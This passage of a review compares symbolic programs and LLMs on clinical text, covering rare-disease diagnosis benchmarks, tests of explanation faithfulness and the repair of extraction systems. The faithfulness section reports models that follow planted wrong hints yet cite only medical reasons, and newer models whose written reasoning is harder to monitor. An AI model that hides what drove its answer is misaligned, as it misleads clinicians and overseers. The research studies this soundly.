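Some of the features missing from the curated lists were real. Groza and colleagues checked 130 of the commercial models' more surprising suggestions by hand. They found published evidence for 42%, while another 27% were already in a second database and 31% were wrong. LIRICAL, a symbolic program that works out how much each finding counts for or against each disease, did about as well with profiles written by Claude as with those from Orphanet, and better with the HPO's own. When asked directly for a diagnosis, the LLMs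 rarely listed the right disease in their top ten for more than 10% of patients.

### Language models against knowledge-based diagnosis tools

The best-known comparison favours the symbolic tool. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy...* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2025) compared seven LLMs with Exomiser, a program that many genetics laboratories use, on the clinical findings of 5,213 patients. Exomiser normally analyses genes as well, but in this test it received only the findings. It ranked the correct disease first for 35.5% of patients, compared with 23.6% for the best LLM, OpenAI's o1-preview from September 2024. The correct disease was in Exomiser's top ten for 58.5% of patients and in o1-preview's for 36.8%. Some of the researchers belong to the Monarch Initiative, which developed Exomiser.

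Kafkas, Abdelhakim and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite result a few days earlier in *The application of Large Language Models to the phenotype-based prioritization*. They found that LLMs ranked the gene responsible for a patient's disease at least as well as Exomiser's methods. Their LLMs, which included a November 2023 version of GPT-4, were older than o1-preview, so newer models can't explain the difference.

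The tasks were quite different, however. Reese and colleagues asked the LLMs to name a disease out of all those that exist. Kafkas and colleagues gave them between 5 and 100 genes to rank, one correct and the rest chosen at random. An LLM that would never name an obscure gene unprompted may still rank it above random genes because it fits the symptoms better. A hospital that has sequenced a patient's genes and narrowed down the candidates has a similar task, although its remaining candidates would probably be harder to tell apart than random ones.

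Later work points towards using the two kinds of system together. In *LA-MARRVEL* (2025), LLMs given only a prompt ranked the right gene first in only 12% to 15% of cases, fewer than Exomiser or LIRICAL, but they were useful for reordering another program's list. *RareCollab* (2026), a system that uses LLMs to combine several kinds of patient data, found the right answer more often than Exomiser, by 20% to 27%.

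### When the answer key and the knowledge base share a source

Tests on published cases may overstate how well the symbolic tools perform. A curator who reads a case report may add the patient's findings to the disease's profile, and another project may turn the same report into a test case. The program then compares the patient with a profile based partly on that patient's own findings.

In *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on Phenomizer, another program that matches findings with HPO profiles. They used more than 10,000 cases from the collection Reese and colleagues had drawn on. For about three-quarters of the cases, the correct disease's profile cited the case's own report, and for a fifth, that report was the profile's only source. Before testing each case, the researchers removed from the profile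 everything that only the case's own report supported. The share of patients for whom Phenomizer ranked the right disease first fell from 44.8% to 12.2%.

They didn't make this correction for Exomiser, so nobody knows how much of its lead in the earlier test would remain. The correction may be too harsh in some cases, since a real clinic would use the complete profiles, including everything learned from earlier patients. LLMs could also have an unfair advantage if their training data included the case reports. After the correction, combining Phenomizer's ranking with an LLM's improved on Phenomizer alone by an average of about 8 percentage points across eight open LLMs.

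A month earlier, many of the same researchers had sorted such cases by how common the disease is. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) called a disease ultra-rare if it affects fewer than 1 person in 100,000 and less rare if it affects more. The table shows how often each system ranked the right answer first.

| System | Less rare | Ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Eight small open LLMs | 7.2–40.6% | 0.7–4.6% |
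| Five medical LLMs | 35.6–46.9% | 3.6–7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Exomiser, findings only | 21.2% | 13.3% |
| The researchers' own profile-matching program | 31.4% | 25.6% |

The pattern is close to what advocates of symbolic systems would predict. The LLMs were better on the less rare diseases, but most of them did far worse on the ultra-rare ones, while the profile-matching program did only slightly worse. The LLMs' drop matters for hospitals that can run only a small LLM on their own computers.

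But the result is weaker than it looks in the table. The gap between the matching program and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on ultra-rare diseases could be due to chance. The program's 25.6% already includes a correction for shared sources, but a stricter correction lowers it to 5.2%, well below DeepSeek's score. Exomiser ranked genes rather than diseases, so its figures aren't strictly comparable. A few diseases with many patients also make the LLMs' drop in accuracy look larger than it is. When the researchers gave every disease equal weight, the LLMs' accuracy was two to six times lower on ultra-rare diseases, rather than ten or twenty times. This may partly explain why Groza and colleagues, who counted each disease once, found no meaningful link between a disease's prevalence and how well LLMs described it.

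The same study shows why abstention can't rescue a system that is rarely right. If a system gets a share p of all cases right and answers only a share c of them, its accuracy on the cases it answers can't exceed

min(1, p / c)

Suppose an LLM is right about 43 of 1,000 patients and answers only for the 100 it is most confident about. Even if it is more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one, only 43 of those 100 answers will be right.

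The matching program had more correct answers to choose from. When the researchers kept only the 10% of ultra-rare cases in which its first choice was furthest ahead of its second, it was right in 74% to 81% of them. With the same method, Exomiser's accuracy rose from 13.3% to 29.0%. For the DeepSeek models, selecting cases by the model's own stated confidence worked about as well as using the matching program's lead. None of the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings ever qualified for a confident answer, because the lead tends to grow with the number of findings.

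### Questions that the guidelines don't cover

A patient with a common disease can still be a rare case if the standard treatment is impossible or has already failed. In *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned recent case reports into 639 questions about such patients. A typical question describes the patient up to the point where the usual options have run out, and asks what to do next. They changed details such as the patient's age and added unrelated illnesses so that the questions didn't simply repeat the reports.

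GPT-5.2 answered 56% of the questions correctly from memory, and the best of three specialised medical models answered 42%. When the researchers supplied related case reports from a collection of about 54,000, GPT-5.2's score rose to as much as 82%. As with the diagnosis codes, giving the model written sources greatly improved its results on unusual cases.

In practice the gain would probably be smaller. The collection included the report behind each question, but no such report would exist for a truly unprecedented patient. GPT-5.2 also helped write the questions and judged all the answers, including its own, although doctors agreed with 93% of a sample of its judgments. The models still made many mistakes when the researchers gave them the right report. In more than 40% of these mistakes by the leading general-purpose models, the model did not answer the question as written, for example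 by adding later stages of treatment when asked only for the next step.

### Cases that every system failed

The worst results come from *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, October 2026), which tested seven AI systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 32 cases from clinical practice. Doctors passed 47 of the 224 answers, or 21%. The best systems passed 8 cases and the worst passed 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All seven failed the same 11 cases, and no system expressed doubt on any case it failed.

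These results reveal very little about how well the systems read text, because 31 of the 32 cases included an X-ray, another scan or a photograph, and many of the failures began with a misread image, such as a second fracture that all seven systems missed. Sharma and colleagues also chose each case because it had a feature they expected to defeat the systems, so the 79% failure rate does not show how often the systems fail in ordinary use. No doctors took the same test for comparison. The researchers may sell evaluations based on the cases they have kept secret, which gives them some interest in the test being hard.

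In the only case without an image, the patient had an alarming symptom that was harmlessly explained elsewhere in the text. Six of the seven systems still recommended tests for a serious disease, which is a failure of reading or judgment, though this is only one case.

The shared failures still matter for a hospital that plans to use one LLM to check another. Any two systems both passed or both failed a case 74% of the time, compared with the 67% expected if their failures were independent. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong option. The test's design probably contributed, because several wrong options were answers the systems had already given when asked the question in open form. Even so, a second LLM may give less protection than it appears to. A check by a different kind of system could be more independent, as in the study of Crohn's disease, where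 rules and GPT-4 were nearly always right when they agreed.

### The comparison nobody has run

None of these studies tests a well-built symbolic system and a current LLM on the same unusual clinical notes. The coding studies compare neural models with each other, sometimes with hand-written reference material added. Exomiser and similar programs use explicit knowledge, but they start from a list of coded findings, so somebody has to read the notes first. The studies that compared rules with LLMs on real notes reported averages, or scores for categories that were not chosen for their rarity.

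A fair test would need separate sets of notes with rare wording, rare diseases and rare combinations of facts, with enough of each to support a claim about safety. The developers of the symbolic system would need months to build it and should not see the test notes. The LLM should be tested with and without the symbolic system's ontology, to show whether any advantage of the symbolic system comes from the ontology or the parser. Researchers would also have to count silent failures separately from abstentions, since otherwise a parser that flags a strange phrase would get the same score as an LLM that confidently misreads it.

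## Experiments on whether a model's explanation matches its decision

An LLM that misreads a clinical note can usually still give a confident explanation for its answer. A doctor can check the answer against an accurate quotation from the note, but a developer looking for the cause of the error needs an explanation that reflects how the model reached it. Researchers test this property, called faithfulness, by changing the text and checking whether the answer and the explanation change accordingly.

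### What a neural model can offer as an explanation

Word importance scores rate each word or phrase by its influence on the output. Huang and colleagues reviewed 42 clinical papers from 2018 to 2022 and found that attention was the most common source of these scores, used in 11 papers. Using attention weights requires no extra computation because the model already calculates them. A high weight shows that the model mixed a lot of one word's information into another word's vector, but this information may not have affected the label, since later layers may not use it.

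LIME and SHAP, which three papers each used, don't require access to the model's internals. LIME makes many altered copies of a note, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. One team used it to show which words in a doctor's order for a brain scan led the model to predict an abnormality.

SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the effect of adding a phrase over every order in which the phrases could be added. Take the note that contains both "no tobacco" and "smoked 3 packs per day". Suppose a classifier gives "never smoked" a probability of 40% without either phrase, 95% with only "no tobacco", 5% with only the smoking history and 63% with both. The scores are:

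"no tobacco": ½ × [(95 − 40) + (63 − 5)] = +56.5 points

smoking history: ½ × [(5 − 40) + (63 − 95)] = −33.5 points

They add up to 23 points, the difference between 40% and 63%. A developer could see from them that the denial outweighed the smoking history, but not that the model had treated "no tobacco" as a statement about the patient's whole life.

An LLM can also quote the passage that supports its answer, and a simple program can confirm that the passage is in the note. If the quotation is a faithful explanation, deleting the passage should normally change the answer.

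An LLM can also write out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought. The reasoning can influence the answer only if it comes first, because the model computes each new token from the earlier ones. A faithful chain of thought would show how the model combined the facts, for example that it read a denial of tobacco use as covering only the present.

Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can also try to translate them into words. These translations could reveal influences on its decision that are missing from its written reasoning.

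### Removing the evidence one piece at a time

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested quotations and written reasoning together. They gave 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam to three commercial LLMs from 2025. Each model listed up to five reasoning steps, quoted the question exactly for each one, and then gave its answer. The researchers replaced the quoted passages in the question with "REDACTED", one at a time, and asked the question again each time. In a separate experiment, they added a line to the question saying that a wrong option was correct.

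| | GPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to the original questions | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Redactions that changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Wrong hints followed | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanations that mentioned the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

Because so few redactions changed the answer, Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the cited steps often didn't produce it. They add that redactions corrected wrong answers more often than they made correct answers wrong, at rates of 31% and 5% for GPT-5.

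That comparison is misleading, because the 31% comes from only 8 questions GPT-5 had got wrong and the 5% from 92 it had got right. On average, redacting one quotation per question changed four or five of GPT-5's 100 answers from right to wrong and two or three from wrong to right. Accuracy fell for all three models, to 90% for GPT-5, 78% for Claude and 84% for Gemini, as one would expect if at least some of the quoted evidence mattered. (The paper's text gives Claude's drop as one point, but its table and other figures imply eight.)

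### When several findings point to one diagnosis

Redundant evidence could also explain why so few redactions changed the answer. One question describes a six-month-old boy with recurrent bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, whose white blood cells contain large bubbles with microbes inside. The diagnosis is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. The model cited all three findings. When the researchers redacted "recurrent bacterial infections", the next sentence still described several hospital stays for infections. The question also still mentioned the boy's silver hair, which none of the other four options would explain.

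A symbolic system could also fail this test. Suppose one rule inferred the disease from the silver hair and another from the blood cells. Removing either finding would leave the diagnosis unchanged, so the system would score zero, even though its trace correctly listed both rules. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

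A better test would remove all the quoted evidence at once and compare the effect with removing the same amount of other text. If the model still gave the same answer without the quoted evidence, it must have relied on something it hadn't cited. The answer options alone might have been enough, or the model might have been trained on the question, because this collection has been public since 2021. Until somebody runs such a test, the 10% figure is weak evidence of unfaithfulness.

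Redundancy should be less of a problem in hospital notes, where a smoking history may appear only once. But researchers have hardly begun to run these tests on notes. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) found only one clinical study that tested faithfulness by removing evidence, and that study used multiple-choice questions.

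### Hints that the explanation leaves out

The experiment with wrong hints is more convincing, because redundancy can't explain its result. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91% to 26%, Claude's from 89% to 20% and Gemini's from 87% to 13%. The hint was clearly a cause of most of these wrong answers, yet GPT-5 and Gemini justified them with medical reasons alone. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, but it followed 80% of the wrong hints both when it mentioned them and when it didn't.

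The design probably exaggerated the problem somewhat. The hint stated that one option was correct, and a model trained to follow instructions may treat this as information from the person in charge. The prompt also asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning, which left little room for anything else. The researchers counted mentions by searching for text patterns such as "based on the hint", which would miss unusual phrasing. However, they found no errors when they checked a sample by hand.

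Similarly, if a hospital referral letter contained a wrong diagnosis, a model might repeat it and cite the patient's symptoms as the reason. A doctor could easily mistake the model's answer for independent confirmation of the diagnosis in the letter.

A subtler influence had almost no effect. The researchers showed the models three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B, then asked a question with a different answer. The models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the much older GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 lost up to 36% of their accuracy in a comparable test.

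Afolabi and colleagues also asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the three models' answers to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The physicians rated GPT-5's answers as clearly more accurate and complete, while the laypeople rated all three models about equally well. The GPT-5 answers that physicians rated most accurate tended to be the hardest for laypeople to understand. These results suggest that patients would have trouble spotting medical errors. They don't measure faithfulness, because nobody can tell from reading an explanation whether it matches the model's decision.

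### Why correct answers scored lower

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar removal test on 150 exam questions with six models, none of them among the strongest of 2026. Each model listed the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed these from the question one at a time. The faithfulness score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changed the answer. The researchers also measured how similar a model's reasoning was when it answered the same question ten times, and how often its answer stayed the same after the question was reworded.

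Only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer. The score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for wrong ones, and models that answered more consistently also scored lower. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them with plausible medical language.

Unstable answers could produce the same pattern. When a model has low confidence in an answer, any alteration may change it, and low confidence is more likely when the answer is wrong. The study doesn't appear to include the obvious control of asking the unaltered question again and subtracting the changes that occur anyway. The rewording test is a rough substitute, because it was meant to leave all the clinical details in place.

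| Model | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording the question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept did. These three models' scores may therefore reflect instability more than faithfulness. For DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma, the cited concepts seem to have had some influence of their own on the answers.

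In the study's main worked example, GPT-4o-mini read about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect and cited "DiGeorge Syndrome" and "Hypoparathyroidism" among its reasons. The researchers counted both as genuine causes because removing them changed the answer. But the model inferred both, and neither appears in the case as the paper summarises it, so it isn't clear what the researchers removed.

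Bolla and colleagues also warn against trusting agreement between models. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but their lists of cited concepts overlapped by only 9%. When a single model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists overlapped by only 3% to 14%, which makes the 9% less alarming. The measure probably counts different names for one finding as different concepts.

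### The effect of asking for reasons

Asking a model to write out its reasoning can also make its answers worse. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested 95 LLMs on 87 tasks in nine languages, using health records, case reports and online consultations. They compared asking for only the answer with asking for step-by-step reasoning first. With reasoning, 82 of the 95 models scored lower. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3. Stronger models generally lost less, so the loss may be small or absent in models from late 2026, which the study couldn't include.

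The losses were larger when the reasoning was longer. Words typical of the reasoning behind wrong answers included numbers, units and abbreviations such as "plt" for platelet count. An expert reviewer also found cases where a model treated a patient's past condition as current, similar to labeling a former smoker as a current one. On three tasks with hospital records, another LLM acting as judge found unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's reasoning and 25.4% of Llama-3.3-70B's.

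Asking for written reasoning changed the results, which suggests, if anything, that the reasoning affected the answers, although the different prompt may account for part of the change. These results don't measure faithfulness, however. A hospital should test an LLM with the same request for an explanation that it plans to use, because a system that scored well when it gave only answers may do worse once it has to explain them.

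### Incomplete or unfaithful

Barez and colleagues argue that a model's written reasoning isn't enough to explain its decision unless someone has checked it by other means. They found that 14 of 35 medical papers from 2024 and 2025 that used written reasoning ignored this limit and relied on the reasoning as an account of what the model was doing.

One example from Barez and colleagues concerns simple arithmetic. Researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity as it added 36 and 59, and found that it combined a stored pattern for adding numbers of roughly that size with a separate calculation. When they asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues think such gaps between explanation and computation are hard to avoid, because a model does many things in parallel and a written account can follow only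 one line of thought.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object specifically to the evidence from hints. They argue that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since any short account of a complicated process leaves things out. They worked mostly with small open models and general-knowledge questions. In their tests, the usual method labelled at least 80% of the small models' explanations unfaithful because they didn't mention a hint that had changed the answer. But replacing those same explanations with three dots changed the answer in up to 60% of cases, so the written reasoning had evidently affected the answer even though it omitted the hint.

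They then separated two ways in which a hint can work. If p is the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer, then:

direct effect = p(hint, original reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, reasoning written under the hint) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

Suppose p, the probability of the hinted answer, is 10% without the hint. It rises to 30% if the researchers add the hint but keep the original reasoning, and to 50% if they leave out the hint but insert the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing it. The direct effect is then 20 points and the indirect effect 40 points, so much of the hint's influence comes through the reasoning, even though the reasoning doesn't mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. With one larger model,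 Qwen3-32B, and another kind of hint, the reasoning lowered the probability of the hinted answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models explain themselves repeatedly. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one small model but stayed below 50% for the other two. It hardly rose for hints hidden in the question's formatting. An LLM judged whether each explanation mentioned the hint, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. Even if the judge wrongly reported a mention in only 5% of explanations, it would do so at least once in 16 explanations 56% of the time.

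Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. Barez and colleagues don't require an explanation to list every internal calculation, only the critical causes. But a hint that changes the answer is a critical cause. An explanation that carries the hint's influence to the answer while giving medical reasons instead could mislead a doctor more than one that had no effect on the answer. A doctor will also normally read one explanation, not 16. Barez and colleagues reply to Zaman and Srivastava in one sentence, that any notable degree of unfaithfulness remains dangerous, which doesn't address the distinction.

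Barez and colleagues discuss the view that written reasoning is more faithful on hard tasks, because the model needs the intermediate steps to reach the answer. If so, written reasoning may be least reliable as an explanation for simple extraction. An LLM doesn't need written steps to find a tumour's size in a clear sentence, so its stated reason need not match how it found the answer.

### Reading a model's internal activity

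A model's internal activity can sometimes reveal what its written explanation omits. Zaman and Srivastava examined this activity while their models wrote explanations that never mentioned the professor's hint. They still found words related to the hint, especially near the word "answer" and at turning points such as "however".

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both worked on much more ambitious versions of this idea, hoping to break a model down into understandable parts and work out how they interact. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team described its move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more practical problems. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), saying that it now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring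 models and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

Written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. The experiments on GPT-5 and older models may therefore make current models' explanations look more faithful than they are, at least on problems that newer models can solve silently.

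Newer tools translate a model's internal activity into words more directly. Anthropic has trained Claude to turn its own internal numbers into readable text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which lists the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. It estimates how small changes in the internal numbers would affect the output and discards readings that are mostly noise. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions, though they present the work as preliminary.

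For the smoking note, such a tool might show whether the concept of a former smoker was active when the model answered "never smoked". That would be more useful than a plausible-sounding explanation from the model, but like probing, it wouldn't prove that the concept affected the answer. A translation written by a neural model can also be wrong. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to monitor its models, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. A hospital that rents a commercial LLM can't use them because it sees only the model's text.

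### A faithful record of a wrong rule

Barez and colleagues list sound reasoning among their criteria for a faithful explanation, but they concede that it isn't strictly necessary, because a model can reason badly and report its reasoning accurately. Symbolic systems often do this. The program records the same steps that produce the output, so its trace is faithful by construction, and researchers can tell whether a rule took part without redacting phrases or planting hints.

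Suppose a note says "denies smoking since 2019". A program with the rule that "denies smoking" means a non-smoker would return "never smoked", and its trace would show the rule and the words that matched. The trace explains the program's decision faithfully, but the answer is wrong because the patient quit in 2019. An LLM might correctly answer "former smoker" but give a reason that had little to do with how it reached that answer. A doctor treating this patient would prefer the LLM's answer, while a developer would prefer the program's trace because it shows the rule that will cause the same mistake in every note with the same wording.

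The guarantee covers only the symbolic steps, so it wouldn't extend to the BERT-based classifier inside the Crohn's disease rules. It also wouldn't cover a more readable version of the trace written for doctors. If an LLM condensed 200 steps into a paragraph, that paragraph would again be generated text, and it could omit the step that determined the decision.

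## Finding and correcting errors in development and in clinical use

A developer can use a faithful trace to find a faulty rule, but only after somebody has noticed a wrong answer. The fix must then work without making other answers wrong. Taira and colleagues offered no data on debugging, but other teams have published records of it, mostly from development, when people read the output closely. Fewer people check a system once a hospital relies on it, and some errors have lasted for years.

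### Twenty-six rounds of repairs

*An Extraction Tool for Venous Thromboembolism Symptom Identification in Primary Care Notes* (Novoa-Laurentiev, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, built and repaired a symbolic system called VTExt. It searches primary care notes for symptoms of blood clots in the deep veins or lungs. Doctors often diagnose these clots late because symptoms such as a cough or a swollen leg have many other possible causes. A national quality measure uses VTExt to count patients diagnosed more than 24 hours after a visit at which a clinician recorded a symptom.

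VTExt uses patterns built from lists of symptoms and body parts. It accepts a cough on its own, but it accepts swelling only if the text also names a relevant place, such as the leg. Other patterns detect denials. The researchers tested VTExt in rounds, running it on 10 to 15 new notes each time, and a trained reviewer marked its result for every sentence as right or wrong. The researchers then worked out why each error had happened and changed the patterns before the next round.

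Early versions of VTExt raised many false alarms. One note contained the sentence "She deneis shortness of breath or pleuritic chest pain", and VTExt recorded both symptoms because it didn't recognize the misspelt "denies". In another note, the patient had a painful hip and a red leg, and VTExt attached the pain to the leg. It also missed that "resolution of hypoxia" means the patient's oxygen level has recovered, and it counted a prescription for tablets "as needed for chest pain" as a report of chest pain.

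Some repairs taught the program more phrases that cancel a symptom. Another limited how far it could look. In long sentences, VTExt had been linking symptoms to body parts or denials that belonged to something else, so the researchers tried several maximum distances and settled on 150 characters. They published the scores for four of the 26 rounds:

| Round | Sentences | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
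| 1 | 673 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 9 | 692 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 17 | 489 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 26 | 938 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The drop in round 17 is weak evidence of a setback because VTExt appears, from the figures, to have reported only four symptoms in that round, one of them wrongly. The perfect final score may also reflect an easy batch, since the researchers had decided to stop once precision reached at least 0.95. On notes from patients without clots, precision was 0.85 and recall was 0.90 in the last of five rounds.

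Using new notes each time was a good choice, because a program can't score well on new notes just by having patches for old ones. But the researchers don't describe rerunning VTExt on the earlier notes, so a later change could have undone an earlier repair without anyone noticing. The finished program also still can't handle misspelt words, and its perfect score in the last round suggests only that no misspelling in that batch affected the result.

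The University of Kentucky and Penn State Health then tested VTExt on their own notes. Its precision was 1.00 and 0.98, respectively, but its recall was only 0.66 and 0.61. It missed "black and blue area", meaning a bruise. It also missed the shortness of breath in "SOB not resolved" because it treated "resolved" as a sign that the symptom had gone. That rule is much like the repair for "resolution of", so a sensible correction for one sentence can cause an error in another.

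A BERT-based classifier trained on the Boston notes did worse, with a recall of 0.42 in Kentucky and 0.55 at Penn State. It missed swelling around the "malleoli", the bony bumps of the ankle, because that word hadn't appeared in its training notes. VTExt's developers could fix its error on "black and blue area" by adding one phrase to a list, while fixing the classifier would require new labelled sentences and retraining. However, privacy rules kept the Boston team from reading the other hospitals' notes, which limited the repairs the team could make to either system.

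### Sorting errors by cause

Developers who can sort errors by cause can decide which repair would help most. In *MedError*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran four existing systems, two symbolic and two built on transformers such as BERT, on 4,237 notes from Texas hospitals. They collected 1,187 errors (480 missed findings and 707 false ones), which people sorted into 25 classes.

The most common classes were implied inference, negation and exclusion. In an implied inference, the note suggests a fact without stating it. For example, a nurse may describe how a patient gets out of a chair without writing that the patient needs help. Exclusion covers text that mentions a finding but isn't evidence of it, such as advice to the patient. The word "fall" caused many false reports of falls because it has several meanings.

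Sorting the errors into classes was difficult. Trained reviewers agreed on the class only 60% of the time at first and 68% later. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did best of the six LLMs tested, with an F1 of 0.51 across 26 classes.

All six LLMs classified the errors of symbolic systems better than those of transformers. Liu and colleagues had expected this, because a symbolic system's error can often be traced to a particular part of a rule, such as its list of denials. This would support the view that symbolic systems are easier to debug, but the systems also did different tasks, so the language of the notes may explain some or all of the difference. A symbolic system produced the errors about delirium and other cognitive problems, which clinicians often describe in specific terms, while transformer and hybrid systems produced the errors about daily functioning, which notes often only imply. Classifying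 an error correctly is also easier than finding the line to change. When the researchers used GPT-4o to revise one system's rules, the scores improved only slightly.

### How developers repair a neural model

Developers usually correct a neural model by retraining it on more examples or, if it is an LLM, by changing its instructions, because it has no list of denial phrases to edit.

Retraining shows the model labelled examples and adjusts each weight w a little in the direction that reduces its error on them:

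new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here L measures how wrong the model's answers are, the derivative ∂L/∂w shows how L would change if w increased slightly, and η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this update many times. Every weight can change, so the model can give a new answer for a sentence about smoking after developers add examples about diabetes.

In the French study of keyword rules and CamemBERT, Dong and colleagues planned repeated rounds of this kind. If a classifier's macro-F1 stays below a target such as 90%, the team labels more sentences and retrains it. The developers also look for causes outside the model. For example, annotators may interpret the labelling instructions differently, and more training on the resulting contradictory labels would not fix that.

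Extra training examples can greatly reduce a model's errors. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, used 1,046 transcribed calls to patients in a Chinese heart trial. A small LLM, Qwen2-7B, had to determine from each call whether the patient had died, gone to hospital, had surgery or taken medication, and whether the patient was the one speaking. Its answers agreed with the experts' 72.5% of the time before training and 88.9% after training on real calls. Adding thousands of rewritten and artificial calls raised agreement to 93.7%. Agreement rose on all five questions, though answers for individual calls could still have changed from right to wrong.

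Changing a prompt is quicker, but its effect is harder to predict. Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026), in *Who Fails Where?*, extracted 185 fields from each of 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the womb lining grows elsewhere in the body. Their best model, gpt-oss:20b, got 86.0% of the fields right, compared with 98.4% for a research assistant. They then wrote a prompt naming the seven most important fields. Mean accuracy was 88.8% with this prompt and 87.0% with the general one. Accuracy varied by more than six points from report to report, and the researchers did not test whether the difference between prompts was significant.

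They conclude that the errors reflect the model's limitations rather than gaps in its instructions. This conclusion goes too far, because the new prompt mainly specified which fields mattered. If a model confuses two medical terms, the prompt needs to explain how they differ, not just stress their importance. They also tested only small models that ran on a personal computer, so the result may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

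More specific revisions seem to have helped in a neonatal intensive care unit in India. Singh, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, had GPT-4o-mini draft discharge summaries and revised its prompts 15 times, each time looking at what the summaries had left out. Omissions fell 27%, from 2.48 to 1.81 per patient. But GPT-4o-mini also counted the omissions, and a model may miss the same facts when it checks a summary as when it writes one.

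Repeatedly revising a prompt can also fit it too closely to the test cases. *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes* describes 20 cycles of prompt revision on notes from the same 100 patients, which continued until weighted accuracy passed 90%. VTExt's developers used new notes in every round, which gives a more realistic estimate of how a system will perform on new patients. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* recommends revising prompts only on development notes and keeping a separate set for the final test.

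Developers can also edit weights directly. In one type of method, they add a small correction to a single table of weights, which changes the table's output for an input x by

u(v·x)

The vector u sets the direction of the change in the output, and developers choose v to match the input they want to correct. For other inputs, v·x is rarely exactly zero, so their outputs change too, usually by less. Researchers have used such methods mainly to change single facts. A recurring error, such as reading "no tobacco" as "never smoked", would be harder to isolate, and clinical teams seem to rely on retraining and prompts instead.

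### Checking what else a repair has changed

Software developers use regression testing to catch fixes that introduce new errors. They keep a collection of old cases with known answers and rerun all of them after every change.

In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), researchers repeatedly revised the guidelines that an LLM followed when it marked diseases in text. The revisions recovered disease mentions that the model had missed or misclassified, but they also created new false positives. The analysis covered only ten documents, too few to show how often this happens. Outside medicine, *Can LLMs Credibly Transform the Creation of Panel Data* (2025) describes using LLMs to digitize historical tables. After adding an instruction about tables that wrap onto new lines, the researchers reran their development set to check that errors hadn't increased elsewhere.

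To see what such a check involves for each kind of system, suppose a symbolic program like VTExt and a BERT-based classifier both report chest pain in the "deneis" sentence.

The symbolic program's trace shows that "chest pain" matched the symptom list and that nothing matched the list of denials. The smallest repair is to add "deneis" to the list of denials. The developer knows in advance that this can change the program's output only for text near that string, and can search the whole archive for it and read every case. But the program would still fail on other misspellings, such as "dneies".

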